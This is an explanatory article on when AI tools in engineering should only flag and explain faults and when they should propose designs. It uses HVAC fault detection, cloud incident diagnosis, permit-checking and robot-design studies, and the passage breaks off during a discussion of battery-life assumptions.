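# AI for diagnosis and AI for design in engineering: when AI should explain and flag problems and leave the solution to an engineer

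## Diagnosis and design as two engineering tasks

Engineers use artificial intelligence (AI) for two kinds of work, diagnosis and design. Diagnosis means finding and explaining what is wrong with an existing system, such as a cracked bridge girder, a robot arm that drifts off its path or a web service that keeps timing out. Design means choosing what to build or change so that the result meets its requirements. A single AI system may do both. It can report a fault, propose a repair, draw up the repair and, if it has access, carry it out. People disagree about how many of these steps it should take before an engineer takes over.

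### A claim and a choice

A diagnosis is a claim about something that exists, for example that a valve leaks. The claim is true or false even when nobody can tell which. It can also be about a design that an engineer has already drawn up, since a drawing can contain mistakes.

Specialists in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) have developed a careful vocabulary for diagnosis. *Development of FDD-ON* (Chen, Fricke and colleagues, 2026) presents a structured catalogue of HVAC faults in which a contributing cause leads to a fault, and the fault produces symptoms and has impacts such as wasted energy or uncomfortable rooms. Diagnosis starts from the symptoms and works back to the fault, then to whatever caused it. The fault that started a failure is its root cause. The catalogue lists 469 types of fault and 468 symptoms, so diagnosis in this field often means picking the right entry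 from a long but finite list.

Identifying the right fault can still be hard. Chen and colleagues describe a pressure sensor that reads too low and an outdoor air damper (a movable flap in the duct) that has stuck too far open. Both faults disturb the fan speed, the fan's power use and the position of the cooling valve in much the same way. Some faults barely show for months. For example, a cooling valve stuck nearly shut may cause no strong symptoms in spring or autumn, when the building needs little cooling.

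A design is not true or false in this sense. An engineer laying out a cooling system chooses from many arrangements that would work, and two good engineers with the same brief will draw different ones. Both designs must meet the same requirements. Some of these are constraints, conditions that an engineer can write down and check a drawing against, such as a load limit, a clearance around a machine or a rule in the building code. Other requirements stay unwritten. For example, a tenant may run a server room all weekend, the plant-room door may be too narrow for the new machine, or the owner may plan to sell in two years and refuse to pay for anything that takes ten years to recover its cost. A design can pass every written check and still fail to meet one of these requirements, and people often notice such a requirement only when they see a drawing that violates it.

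Researchers who built expert systems, programs that reason from knowledge written down by specialists, had to separate diagnosis from design to program them. *Expertise in Qualitative Prediction of Behaviour* (Bredeweg, 1992) describes how KADS, a method for building such systems, classifies tasks by their inputs and intended outputs. Analysis tasks, including diagnosis and monitoring, determine properties of a system. Synthesis tasks, including design and planning, produce a description of a structure from a given set of elements. Modification tasks, typically repair and remedy, change some aspect of a system.

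Researchers disagreed more about whether the two tasks can share knowledge. KADS separates facts about the subject from the task, so one description of how valves, coils and pumps affect each other could serve both diagnosis and design. Chandrasekaran's *Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems* uses diagnosis and routine design as its two examples, and gives each its own forms of knowledge and its own strategy. According to Bredeweg, Chandrasekaran held that knowledge should always be represented with a particular use built in. If that is right, skill at diagnosing cooling systems is weak evidence of skill at designing them. But this debate was about hand-built programs. A language model (an AI model that works with text) learns from manuals, fault reports and design documents together, so the debate does not settle what such a model can do.

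### An office building that uses too much electricity

An invented office building will serve as the running example. Its cooling uses 30% more electricity than the engineers' energy model predicted.

A chiller in the plant room cools water, and pumps send it to air handling units, large boxes in which a fan blows air across a coil of pipes. A valve on each coil controls how much cold water flows through. In this building, one large valve does not close fully. Cold water seeps through the coil when nobody needs cooling, so the air comes out too cold and a heating coil further along warms it up again. This wastes energy on both cooling and reheating, but the rooms feel normal and nobody complains.

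Faults like this do stay hidden. The trade publication ACHR News described a museum with the reverse problem, where hot water leaked past a closed heating valve and the chilled-water valve opened to remove the excess heat. The art storage vault kept its proper conditions, so no one at the museum knew anything was wrong. Repairing the valve saved more than $4,000 a year. Thamban (2022), a thesis on chilled-water systems, describes a wider group of faults that increase the energy use of pumps and chillers. A building management system cannot easily detect most of them.

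An engineer can test the finding in the office building by commanding the valve shut and comparing the air temperature before and after the cooling coil. The two should be roughly equal. If the air leaves clearly colder and the sensors are accurate, water is getting past the valve.

That test shows whether the valve leaks, but not whether the leak accounts for the whole 30%. Part of the gap may come from an error in the prediction. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, a review of 66 studies, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI-generated energy model can run without errors and give plausible numbers while containing the wrong floor areas or operating schedules. A building compared with such a model could appear to waste energy when it doesn't.

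If the valve does leak and the leak explains most of the excess, there are at least three possible remedies. The entries below are invented examples.

| Remedy | What it does | Cost and risk | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| New valve | Stops the leak | Low cost; one air handling unit is out of service for a short time | The facilities manager |
| New control sequence (the program that decides when pumps, valves and fans run) | Stops the pumps when no part of the building needs cooling, so that less water leaks | Little or no new hardware; a mistake can affect every floor, and the valve still leaks | The facilities manager and a controls engineer, and the tenants if operating hours change |
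| New chiller | Produces the same cooling with less electricity | High cost and a long project; the valve still leaks | The owner and a design engineer, and often the building authority |

Installing a new chiller because of a leaking valve is easier to justify if the present chiller is near the end of its life and the owner has already set aside money to replace it. Sensor data would not show that the owner had done so. The new control sequence might be the best choice for a building whose tenants all leave at six, but a poor one where someone works through the night. The leaking valve is the same finding in every case, and it does not determine which remedy to choose. In US practice, a licensed engineer would usually also be in responsible charge of the chiller replacement, directing the work and personally making or supervising its engineering decisions.

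### From a flag to a finished change

AI outputs can commit the people who receive them to very different degrees. Seven kinds of output, from the least committing to the most, look like this in the office building:

1. **Flag.** Cooling electricity is 30% above the prediction. A flag gives notice that something may be wrong and proposes no remedy.
2. **Explanation.** Air leaves the main cooling coil colder than it enters, even when the valve should be shut, and the heating coil makes up the difference.
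3. **Ranked causes.** A leaking valve is most likely, then a faulty temperature sensor, then an error in the prediction.
4. **List of remedies.** The owner could replace the valve, change the control sequence or replace the chiller.
5. **One recommended remedy.** Replace the valve.
6. **Finished design.** The exact valve, its size, the drawing and the work order are ready for approval. For the control sequence, the equivalent is the finished code.
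7. **Change carried out.** An agent, which is a language model with tools and permission to take many steps by itself, loads the new control sequence into the building's controllers.

At each step, the AI settles something that a person would otherwise have to decide, such as where a technician should look first when it ranks possible causes, or which options to exclude when it lists remedies.

Some existing tools only flag a problem, while others also try to explain it. The tool in *Data-Driven Detection of Leaking Valves in Air Handling Units* reads temperatures and water flow and puts an alert on the operator's dashboard within two seconds, but goes no further. *Physics-Informed Large Language Models for HVAC Anomaly Detection with Autonomous Rule Generation* (2025) aims to provide an explanation. It compares its approach with a conventional classifier that returns only a code, such as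 "Fault_Class_ID: 3". The language model is meant to name the fault in words (such as a stuck outdoor air damper), cite the evidence (the damper's position stays at 20% while the command to it varies) and judge its severity. An operator would then know to inspect the damper, which they couldn't work out from the class number alone.

The standard way to divide such work comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It has four stages, any of which a machine may perform: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The seven outputs fit these stages fairly well.

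| Stage | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Flag |
| Analysing information | Explanation, ranked causes |
| Selecting an action | List of remedies, one recommended remedy, finished design |
| Carrying out the action | Change carried out |

Two of the placements are rough. Flagging a problem requires some analysis, because someone has to set a baseline and a threshold before a reading can count as abnormal. A finished design belongs under selecting an action, but it contains many selections, down to the pipe fittings, and the person who approves it may notice only a few of them. The boundary between diagnosis and design falls between the second and third stages, and experiments with human operators have also singled out this boundary.

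A machine can also do more or less of the work within a single stage. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reproduce a ten-level scale that they credit to Parasuraman and colleagues. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a human objects within a set time. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. The order of seven outputs misses the difference between levels 5 and 6 because it considers only what the AI hands over, not whether a human must approve it. A one-line recommendation that takes effect unless someone objects within ten minutes does more to determine what happens to a building than a full set of drawings that still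 needs review.

For that reason, some researchers classify AI systems by who decides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and distinguishes a model's output from an agent's action. Neubauer and colleagues use four levels of responsibility. At the first, the AI advises and a human decides. At the second, the AI produces something, such as code or a report, and a human reviews it before use. At the third, the AI acts alone where little is at stake, and at the fourth, it acts alone where safety is at stake. Four of their 66 studies reached the third level, and none reached the fourth. These levels don't separate diagnosis from design, so a tool that only explains the leak and a tool that recommends a new valve would both count as advisory.

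### Where the line blurs

Naming the cause of a fault often names the remedy too. *Troubleshooting Guide*, a page from a Trane manual for a chilled-water cooling coil, pairs each probable cause with a solution. The solution for air in the coil is to bleed the coil, for a failed pump to repair or replace the pump, and for an undersized system to replace the system. A technician who accepts one of these causes has all but accepted the repair, and for an undersized system, a short diagnosis leads straight to a major purchase. Other solutions in the guide call for more diagnosis. For water that is not cold enough, the entry is "check chiller", and for too little water flow, the guide lists two further causes.

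How much a diagnosis narrows the choice of repair depends on how far back it traces the cause. Chen and colleagues give the example of a stuck damper. If the wires to its controller have come loose, someone can reconnect them at almost no cost. If the motor that moves the damper has failed, it may need replacing, which costs far more in parts and labour. "The damper is stuck" is true in both cases, so it does not establish which repair is needed. They add that records of contributing causes are rare and that existing tools cannot readily automate the search for these causes, so a diagnosis will often stop before the remedy is clear.

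The wording of a finding can also influence the choice of solution. "The valve leaks" and "the pumps run when nobody needs cooling" may both be true of the same building on the same night, but the first suggests a new valve and the second a new control sequence.

The line between diagnosis and design also blurs when an engineer reviews a design. Suppose the owner orders a new chiller, and a reviewer finds that the drawings show a pump too small for it or a pipe that runs through a beam. These findings are true or false claims about existing drawings, so the review is a diagnosis within the design process. An AI system that did the review would be flagging and explaining problems, even though nothing had been built yet. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' definition of a fault, which covers poorly designed processes, such as one with a wrongly sized pump, as well as broken parts and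 wrong software settings. Correcting the pump size, however, is a remedy. It may change the pipework, the power supply and the space the pump needs, in which case the reviewer is designing.

### The position and its main rival

The position examined here is that in some engineering work, AI should do no more than flag a fault, explain it and rank the possible causes. An engineer then works out the remedy without a ready-made proposal. Part of the difficulty is identifying which work this should apply to.

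The main opposing view is that AI may propose anything, including a finished design, as long as a competent person checks the proposal before anyone acts on it. Supporters of both views can agree that no AI system should change the office building's controls on its own authority. They disagree about whether an engineer who checks a finished proposal gets as good a result as one who starts from the diagnosis and chooses the solution.

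Neubauer and colleagues recommend that AI used to train technicians and guide them through maintenance be "explanatory, not executive", meaning that it should retrieve and explain trusted procedures but not generate new maintenance actions. For building energy models, they would let the AI write the whole model and have a qualified engineer review it before anyone relies on it for an investment or for control.

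## How AI finds and explains faults, and how it errs

When an AI system diagnoses a fault and an engineer chooses the remedy, the remedy can only be as good as the diagnosis. Fault-detection software can flag a healthy machine, miss a broken one, or identify the right part for the wrong reason. Tracing the method from the first sensor reading to the final explanation helps show where each error comes from.

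### From a reading to an explanation

Fault detection starts with measurements. In the office building with the leaking valve, these include the air temperatures before and after the main cooling coil, the valve's position, the water flow and the fan speed.

The software also needs a model of expected behaviour, which is a way to work out what the readings should be when nothing is wrong. *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* (Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa, 2026) describes the main ways to supply one. Engineers can write rules that link an observation to a cause, although a large set is hard to maintain because the rules depend on each other. They can write a model of the system, such as a set of equations, and use it to calculate what the sensors should show. Or they can train a machine-learning program on past data. The pattern it learns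 is reliable only while the building behaves as it did in that data. If the valve was already leaking when the data was collected, the program may learn the leak as normal.

The difference between the measured and the expected value is the residual:

r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

Here y(t) is the measurement at time t, and ŷ(t) is the model's prediction for that time. When the valve is shut, air that enters the coil at 22.0°C should leave at about 22.0°C. If it leaves at 18.6°C, the residual is −3.4°C.

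Residuals are almost never exactly zero, because sensors drift and models are imperfect. So someone sets a threshold, τ, and the software raises a flag only when the residual exceeds it in either direction:

|r(t)| > τ

A threshold of 1.5°C would flag this coil. Engineers may also add a waiting time, because a coil stays cold for a while after its valve closes.

The flag shows that the air is too cold, but not why, so the next step is isolation, or working out which part is faulty. Software does this by comparing several residuals, or the same residual under different conditions. For example, a leaking valve and a temperature sensor that reads 3.4°C too low can produce the same residual at the coil. If the operator stops the chilled-water pumps, a residual caused by the leak will fade, while one caused by the sensor will stay.

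How a reading changes over time also helps isolate a fault. Chen and colleagues point out that most HVAC algorithms record only whether a reading is too high or too low. They often leave out a slow response, which can indicate a fouled cooling coil, and an oscillation, which can indicate a valve that keeps overshooting its position. Some tools also skip isolation and report a symptom, such as abnormal air flow, or an impact, such as a rise in chilled-water use, as the fault itself, so the technician still has to diagnose the cause.

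A language model adds most to the older methods in the last step, which is explaining the finding in words. For fault diagnosis, Neubauer and colleagues would keep conventional algorithms and rule libraries as the default tools, and use the language model to link alarms, manuals, logs and work orders into an account that people can understand. In the office building, a conventional program could compute the −3.4°C. A language model could add that a technician replaced the valve's motor in March, and that the manual requires recalibration afterwards.

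Language models have done less well when they had to classify sensor readings by themselves. In one study that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 identified faults in a standard set of air handling unit data with 29.5% accuracy. After the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further on labelled examples), its accuracy rose to nearly 100%, and it stayed above 98% on air handling units from another dataset. But they had to fine-tune it separately for chillers and for the terminal units that regulate air supply to individual rooms. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the 29.5% is a poor guide to current models. The need for separate training is still relevant to buyers, because their equipment may differ from the equipment on which a model reached nearly 100%.

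In another study in the review, a rule-mining program removed more than 95% of the candidate rules, and a language model then worked with the rest. The best of five models reached 89.1% accuracy on data from a real office building.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A tool's detection rate is the share of faulty units that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound units that it flags. An engineer who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, which depends on both rates and on how common faults are (the base rate).

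As a hypothetical example, suppose a company maintains 1,000 air handling units, of which 5% are faulty. Its tool catches 90% of the faulty units and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

- Of the 50 faulty units, the tool flags 45 and misses 5.
- Of the 950 sound units, it flags 95.
- It raises 140 flags in total, and 45 of them are right. That is 32%.

The share of flags that are right is called precision:

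precision = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false alarms) = 45 ÷ (45 + 95) = 0.32

A tool that classifies nine out of ten units correctly can still be wrong about two flags in three when sound units outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1. Even if it misclassifies only a small share of the sound units, those false flags can outnumber the faulty units it catches.

The company can change the threshold, but it then trades one error for the other. The table continues the invented example.

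| Threshold | Faulty units flagged (of 50) | Faulty units missed | Sound units flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5°C | 49 | 1 | 285 | 15% |
| 1.5°C | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| 3.0°C | 30 | 20 | 19 | 61% |

The system would flag the valve in the office building, with its residual of −3.4°C, at all three settings. At the highest setting, it would miss a smaller leak that cooled the air by 2°C. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the company would need better sensors, a better model of expected behaviour or more evidence for each decision.

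Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa collected published detection and false-alarm rates for chillers and air handling units. The table shows the average rates for five methods, and the last column applies them to the invented company, where 5% of units are faulty.

| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | 25% | 3% | 30% |
| Model of the system | 60% | 3% | 51% |
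| Neural network | 55% | 7% | 29% |
| Language model without extra training | 28% | 16% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 99% | 1% | 84% |

This ranking is rough because the rates come from different studies with different data. For neural networks alone, the detection rate ranged from 17% to 100%. The results for fine-tuned language models come from very few sources, and the retraining problem described above applies to them.

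Whether a company should prefer missed faults or false alarms depends on what each one costs. Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa price both in energy. In simplified notation, their model is:

energy use with diagnosis = E + W − (detection rate × W) + (false-alarm rate × c × E)

E is the energy that heating and cooling would need in a year without faults, and W is the energy that faults waste. The third term is the waste the owner avoids by repairing the faults the tool detects. The last term is the cost of false alarms, such as needless maintenance, where c is a fraction of E. Missed faults have no separate term because W already includes their waste.

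The simulation covered a million cases for each method, with W between 10% and 40% of E and c between 1% and 10%. Fine-tuned language models saved almost 20% of heating and cooling energy in offices, models of the system about 12%, language models without extra training about 6%, and if-then rules about 5%. The energy needed to run the software made almost no difference in an office and a slight difference in a single-family house.

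The 20% saving is close to the most any tool could achieve under these assumptions. If faults add 25% to the energy a building needs, the middle of the assumed range, removing every fault cuts its actual use by 20%. The result therefore depends heavily on how much waste is assumed, and on the assumption that detection rates from published experiments hold all year.

The formula also leaves out the base rate, and including it can change which error matters more. At the middle of the assumed ranges, one more percentage point of detection saves about 4.5 times as much energy as one more point of false alarms wastes, but this treats the whole building as affected by faults. Among the 1,000 units, one more point of detection finds only half a faulty unit on average, while one more point of false alarms adds 9.5 needless visits. If the energy saved or wasted per unit stays the same, the false alarms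 waste about four times as much energy as the extra detection saves. For an owner with a few faulty units among many sound ones, false alarms therefore matter more than the formula suggests. The formula also excludes technicians' time, which may well cost more than the energy.

### The right part with the wrong explanation

Detection rates measure how often a tool notices a fault, but an engineer choosing a remedy also depends on the tool's explanation of it. There is less evidence about the quality of those explanations.

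Neubauer and colleagues chose their 66 studies from 142 search records. All 66 are peer-reviewed and appeared between 2023 and March 2026. Nine were mainly about detecting and diagnosing faults. Six of the nine used past data from operating buildings, two used laboratory or user tests, and one used only simulation. None of the nine deployed a language model in a live building. Four of the 66 papers reported pilots, covering three deployments because two papers described the same office. No paper reported sustained use. The reviewers classed no studies as ready for use now, three as near-term, and 63 as research only. One person did all the classifying. The review also left out preprints and vendors' own trials, so it probably lags behind what companies are doing.

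Neubauer and colleagues consider a correct label with incorrect reasoning behind it the most dangerous failure for heating and cooling. In the fine-tuning study described above, near-perfect labels came with wrong accounts of cause and effect. An accuracy score cannot reveal this because it measures only whether the label is correct.

They also describe explanations that are coherent and persuasive but wrong, which non-experts find hard to detect. They expect this problem particularly with heat pumps, which none of the 66 studies covered. Unlike a chiller, a heat pump periodically reverses in winter to melt ice on its outdoor coil, and the air it supplies can turn cooler for a few minutes. A language model that draws on fault records for chillers might attribute the cooler air to a leaking valve. That explanation would use the right terms and fit the temperature reading, but it would be wrong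 because nothing is broken.

The most detailed evidence on explanations comes from cloud software, where researchers can break a system on purpose and know what they broke. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 500 incidents to each of ten AI agents, which combined different agent software and language models, and examined the resulting 5,000 diagnostic runs. The incidents came from RCABench, a benchmark built on an application made up of many small services. The agents searched logs, performance measurements and records of calls between services, then had to name the service where the fault began and draw the path by which it spread to the visible symptom.

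The researchers had mapped the true path for every incident. They scored each agent's path by the links it shared with the true one:

link score = 2 × shared links ÷ (links the agent drew + links in the true path)

If the true path has three links and an agent draws three, two of them correct, the score is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67.

The weakest combination named the right service in 42.6% of incidents, and the strongest in 90.0%. For these correct answers, the average link score ranged from 0.15 to 0.67 across combinations. Replacing the Qwen language model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same agent software raised the share of correct answers from 79.2% to 90.0%, but it hardly improved the account of how the fault spread, with the link score for correct answers going from 0.66 to 0.67. Stronger models have appeared since, so 90% is not an upper limit.

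An engineer who only needs to restart a broken service can do so without knowing the full path. The path matters more when the engineer is choosing a lasting remedy. In the office building, an AI system might name the leaking valve correctly but treat the extra heating it causes as a separate fault. The owner could then pay for work on a heating coil that is working correctly.

Lu and colleagues also examined 154 runs that ended in a wrong answer to learn why the agents failed. Some agents never collected the decisive evidence, and others misread it, for example by confusing the service that made a call with the one that received it. Some kept to an early guess even after seeing evidence against it. In more than half of each language model's failed runs, the agent claimed that a fault had spread from one service to another but had not tested that link.

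The researchers then added checks based on these failures. One check gives the agent a profile of the available data before its first search. Another has the agent audit its approach before it starts and compare its answer with the evidence before it commits. Accuracy rose in all fourteen configurations, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points. The configuration with the largest gain started at only 3.5% accuracy. On a separate set of 400 incidents, run five times, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%.

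The checks helped agents gather evidence more than interpret it. On the benchmark where the researchers counted the failures, the share of runs with an untested link fell from 57.3% to 44.7%. The share in which the agent misread the data rose from 11.8% to 13.6%, which is not a significant change. An engineer reviewing such a diagnosis should therefore ask what each piece of evidence means as well as whether the agent collected it.

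Results are worse when a language model has only a written description to work from. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) assembled 950 incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause or the remedy, and asked language models to supply both. People reviewed three models' answers for 125 incidents and judged 99 of the 375 predicted root causes (26.4%) correct. Of those 99, only 7 were precise, 90 had the right meaning but lacked detail, and 2 contained factual errors.

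A wrong diagnosis can score well on automatic measures that compare its wording with a description of the true cause. In one of the wrong answers, the model was diagnosing why customers of Google's cloud services could not attach files to support requests. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the system that distributes traffic among servers. The model attributed the failure to a problem with "the backend service, API, or database" that handled uploads, which repeats the symptom and lists common sources of faults. The answer still scored well because both texts referred to file uploads and users. Benchmarks that rely on such measures can therefore overstate how well a model diagnoses.

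In the same analysis, 97 of 375 proposed remedies were correct, almost the same share as for root causes. But annotators found invented facts in 177 of the 278 wrong remedies, compared with 84 of the 276 wrong root causes. Tran and colleagues explain that a remedy depends on system-specific details that the symptoms do not reveal, so the models gave generic or unrelated steps instead.

These percentages are a weak guide to what current AI can do. The three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1) are well behind today's best, and none of them could look at logs or run a test. The agents in the study by Lu and colleagues could search for evidence, and they only had to name a service, which is easier than stating what went wrong inside it.

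### Checking drawings and calculations

When AI checks a person's design, the steps are similar, except that a rule or a second calculation replaces the model of expected behaviour. If a code requires a stair to be at least 900 mm wide and the drawing shows 860 mm, the tool should flag the 40 mm shortfall. Software can also recalculate the load on a beam and compare the result with the engineer's figure. Sensor noise is no longer a problem, but the software has to read the drawing correctly and apply the right rule.

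From March to October 2025, the City of Seattle (2026) tested such a tool, CivCheck, on real building permit applications and compared its results with those of city staff who reviewed the same applications. In its summary, the city reports an accuracy of 87% for checks that an application was complete and 92% for checks that the design complied with the code.

According to the City of Seattle's fuller evaluation, CivCheck found 87% of the errors that manual reviewers found when screening applications. This detection rate cannot include errors that the reviewers also missed. For the design checks, reviewers agreed with 92% of the tool's assessments, but agreement can be high even if a tool misses many violations. A tool that passed all 100 checks on a set of drawings when 8 should have failed would agree with a perfect reviewer 92% of the time and find no violations. Nothing suggests that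 CivCheck behaved like this, but the 92% figure alone cannot rule it out. Neither figure measures how often the tool flagged problems that weren't there.

Errors are more common in permit applications than faults are in the fleet of air handling units. In the City of Seattle's *Modernizing Seattle's Permitting Process*, a study of past correction letters found that 50–70% of applications arrived incomplete or incorrect. If 60% of 1,000 applications contain an error, a tool with the same invented rates as before, 90% detection and 10% false alarms, would flag 540 faulty applications and 40 sound ones. That makes 93% of its flags right, compared with 32% for the air handling units. This calculation assumes the tool gives one verdict per application. A tool that runs dozens of checks on every application could still raise many false alarms, because most individual checks should pass.

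Conventional software can do part of the work in these reviews. *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025) describes a system in which language models extract room shapes, schedules and other data from design files. Where it can, COMcheck, a US Department of Energy program, then checks the data for energy-code compliance. COMcheck gives the same output each time for the same input, and an official can audit it. Where its coverage is incomplete or a rule is ambiguous, a language model retrieves the relevant provisions and interprets them. GPT-4o gave the best balance of speed and stability, while smaller models were inconsistent or failed. This arrangement limits how much the language model has to judge, but if the model extracts the wrong window area, COMcheck's result may be wrong even though it applies the rule correctly.

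The alternative is to give a drawing to a model that handles images and text and ask it to do everything, from finding the scale to checking compliance. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) tried this on two floor plans: a labelled plan of a single apartment, and a plan of a building with several apartments and few labels. Two plans can show what kinds of mistakes to look for but are far too few to give an error rate.

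### Risks particular to diagnosis

A confident wrong cause can do more harm than no diagnosis. Of the 276 wrong root causes in the CloudIR-Bench analysis, the annotators classed only 16 as cases where the model withheld a conclusion for lack of evidence. In nearly all the others, an engineer would have received what looked like a finding. A wrong finding can also hide the fault. If an AI system wrongly attributes the fault in the office building to the leaving-air temperature sensor, and a technician adjusts the sensor upwards by 3.4°C, the residual drops to zero and the flag disappears. Water still leaks through the valve, but the tool can no longer detect the leak.

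An engineer can guard against this by testing the diagnosis before acting on it. Stopping the chilled-water pumps for a while would have shown that the sensor was fine. A useful explanation would therefore include a test that could prove it wrong, along with the other causes that fit the same readings.

False alarms waste technicians' time. In the invented example, 95 of the 140 flags are false, so if each flag takes two hours to investigate, technicians will spend 190 hours on sound units. After enough of these visits, they may start to dismiss flags without looking, which is known as alarm fatigue. They will then miss the faults behind the 45 correct flags too, even though the tool's detection rate has not changed. The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. The same team may show both if it uses one tool that often raises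 false alarms and another that rarely flags anything.

Engineers may also stop looking where a tool raises no flag. This can be reasonable for the kinds of fault that the tool checks for. In the example, only 5 of the 860 unflagged units are faulty, so an unflagged unit has about a 0.6% chance of being faulty. That figure doesn't account for kinds of fault that the tool doesn't check for. CivCheck's test covered 67 compliance checks, and a clean result on those doesn't show whether a design meets other requirements. The City of Seattle says its building codes contain thousands of requirements, and it expects some of the complex ones to be hard to automate.

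The city's reviewers said that the tool let them concentrate on the most complex issues, which is the best use of a partial check. This works only if they know which requirements the tool has covered. A report of "no problems found" is less useful to them than a list of what the tool checked, could not read and never examined.

AI agents can make the same mistake. Lu and colleagues found that agents treated silence, flat readings or missing data as a sign of health in 30% of the failed runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 44% of those with Qwen. A service that has crashed may stop sending error messages, just as a broken sensor in the plant room may keep reporting the same normal temperature.

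## How AI generates designs, and how they fail

After a correct diagnosis, someone still has to choose what to change, and AI systems now do this too. Some structural engineers already use them. *Exploring the Promise and Potential Pitfalls of AI in Structural Engineering* (Clayton, 2026) mentions software that drafts framing plans (the layout of beams and columns), a tool from the engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti that generates concept designs for comparison, and a program that speeds up connection design. How far an engineer can rely on such a design depends on how the AI produced it and what checked it along the way.

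### Three ways to produce a design

Suppose the owner of the office building has decided to replace the chiller. An engineer could use a language model for this in three ways.

In the first approach, the language model writes the design directly. The engineer supplies the requirements and the manufacturers' catalogues, and the model returns a chiller, two pumps and a pipe size. No separate program checks the result before the engineer sees it.

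The second is to have the language model write an engineering model, which is a set of equations and conditions that any acceptable design must satisfy. For the chiller, it might include these lines:

- chiller capacity ≥ peak cooling load
- pump pressure ≥ pressure lost in the pipes and coils
- chiller width ≤ width of the plant-room door

A person reads the lines, corrects them and adds what is missing. A solver, not the language model, then chooses the chiller by searching the catalogues for the best combination that satisfies all the lines. Solvers are conventional programs that compute physical behaviour or search for designs that meet written constraints.

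The third way is a loop in which an agent proposes a design, simulates it with a solver, reads the results and revises the design. If the simulation shows too little water flow on the hottest afternoon, the agent tries a larger pump and runs the simulation again. It stops when the design passes every check or when it runs out of time.

Where errors enter depends on how the AI generates the design. A direct design can contain a mistake anywhere, and the finished parts list won't show it. An engineering model can have a wrong or missing line, but a reader may notice it. In a loop, the solver catches the problems it can compute, but anything people left out of the set-up goes unchecked.

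### Thirty robot designs

Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp of Cornell University compared the first two ways in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (September 2026), using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 throughout.

They set two problems. One was to choose parts for a small quadcopter (a drone with four propellers), taking one from each of eight catalogues. Each catalogue listed 33 to 96 candidates, which gives more than 77 billion combinations. The other was to choose parts for a wheeled robot that follows a line on the floor. It needed seven types of part, with 17 to 491 candidates for each, which gives more than 21 trillion combinations.

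For the engineering-model approach, GPT-5.5 received the requirements and a summary of the properties listed in the catalogues, and drafted the constraints. One of them concerns speed:

target speed ≤ motor revolutions per second × wheel diameter × π

A designer then revised the draft, either directly or by asking GPT-5.5 for changes. The final quadcopter model had 34 constraints, and the line-following robot model had 61. A solver used these models to find the Pareto-optimal designs for low cost, high speed and large payload, meaning those that no feasible design can beat on one objective without doing worse on another.

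For the direct approach, GPT-5.5 received the same requirements and catalogues and picked the parts itself. The researchers ran it five times for each objective, each in a new conversation, which gave 15 designs per robot. They tested all 30 designs against the final engineering models.

| Robot | Designs | Broke at least one constraint | Could not be fully evaluated | Verified as feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
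| Quadcopter | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Line-following robot | 15 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 23 | 7 | 0 |

The seven designs in the fourth column broke no constraint that the researchers could check, and some of them might work. But the catalogues lacked some of the properties needed to evaluate them fully. For example, many of the motors that GPT-5.5 chose for the quadcopter had no listed continuous power, which is the power a motor can sustain. A catalogue may give the peak power, but that does not show whether the motor can keep the quadcopter in the air for ten minutes.

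The violations involved several kinds of constraint. The line-following robots broke limits on motor operation, electrical supply, battery life and payload. The quadcopters mostly failed the constraints on the power of the motors and their controllers. GPT-5.5 responded to the objective it was given, but a design could do well on that objective and still break a constraint.

The test put the direct designs at a disadvantage because GPT-5.5 had only the general requirements. It had no solver and never saw the detailed constraints that the researchers used to judge its choices. An engineer who wanted a direct design could include those constraints in the request. The result is therefore good evidence against accepting a parts list from a single request, but weaker evidence about what a language model could do if it were given the constraints.

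### How assumptions decide which designs pass

An expert also wrote a model of the line-following robot without seeing the one GPT-5.5 had helped write. Wilhelm and colleagues solved both models and tested the best designs from each against the other.

Of the 69 Pareto-optimal designs from the expert's model, 29 (42%) met every constraint in the AI-assisted model, 34 broke at least one, and 6 could not be fully evaluated. Of the 34 designs from the AI-assisted model, only 7 (21%) met all of the expert's constraints.

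About half of the designs that a solver had optimised on an expert's model failed the same test as the direct designs. The researchers treat neither model as the truth. A design that breaks a constraint in one may still make a working robot.

Battery life caused the most disagreement. The AI-assisted model allowed for efficiency losses and counted only part of the battery's listed energy as usable, while the expert's model counted all of it. The formula for the quadcopter's flight time shows how much this kind of choice can matter:

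flight time = usable share × battery energy ÷ (hover power + electronics power)

The quadcopter model sets the usable share of the battery's energy at 0.8 and requires at least 600 seconds of flight. Suppose a quadcopter has a 90,000-joule battery and needs 125 watts to hover and 5 watts for its electronics. At a usable share of 0.8, it flies for 554 seconds and fails. At a share of 1, the same quadcopter flies for 692 seconds and passes.

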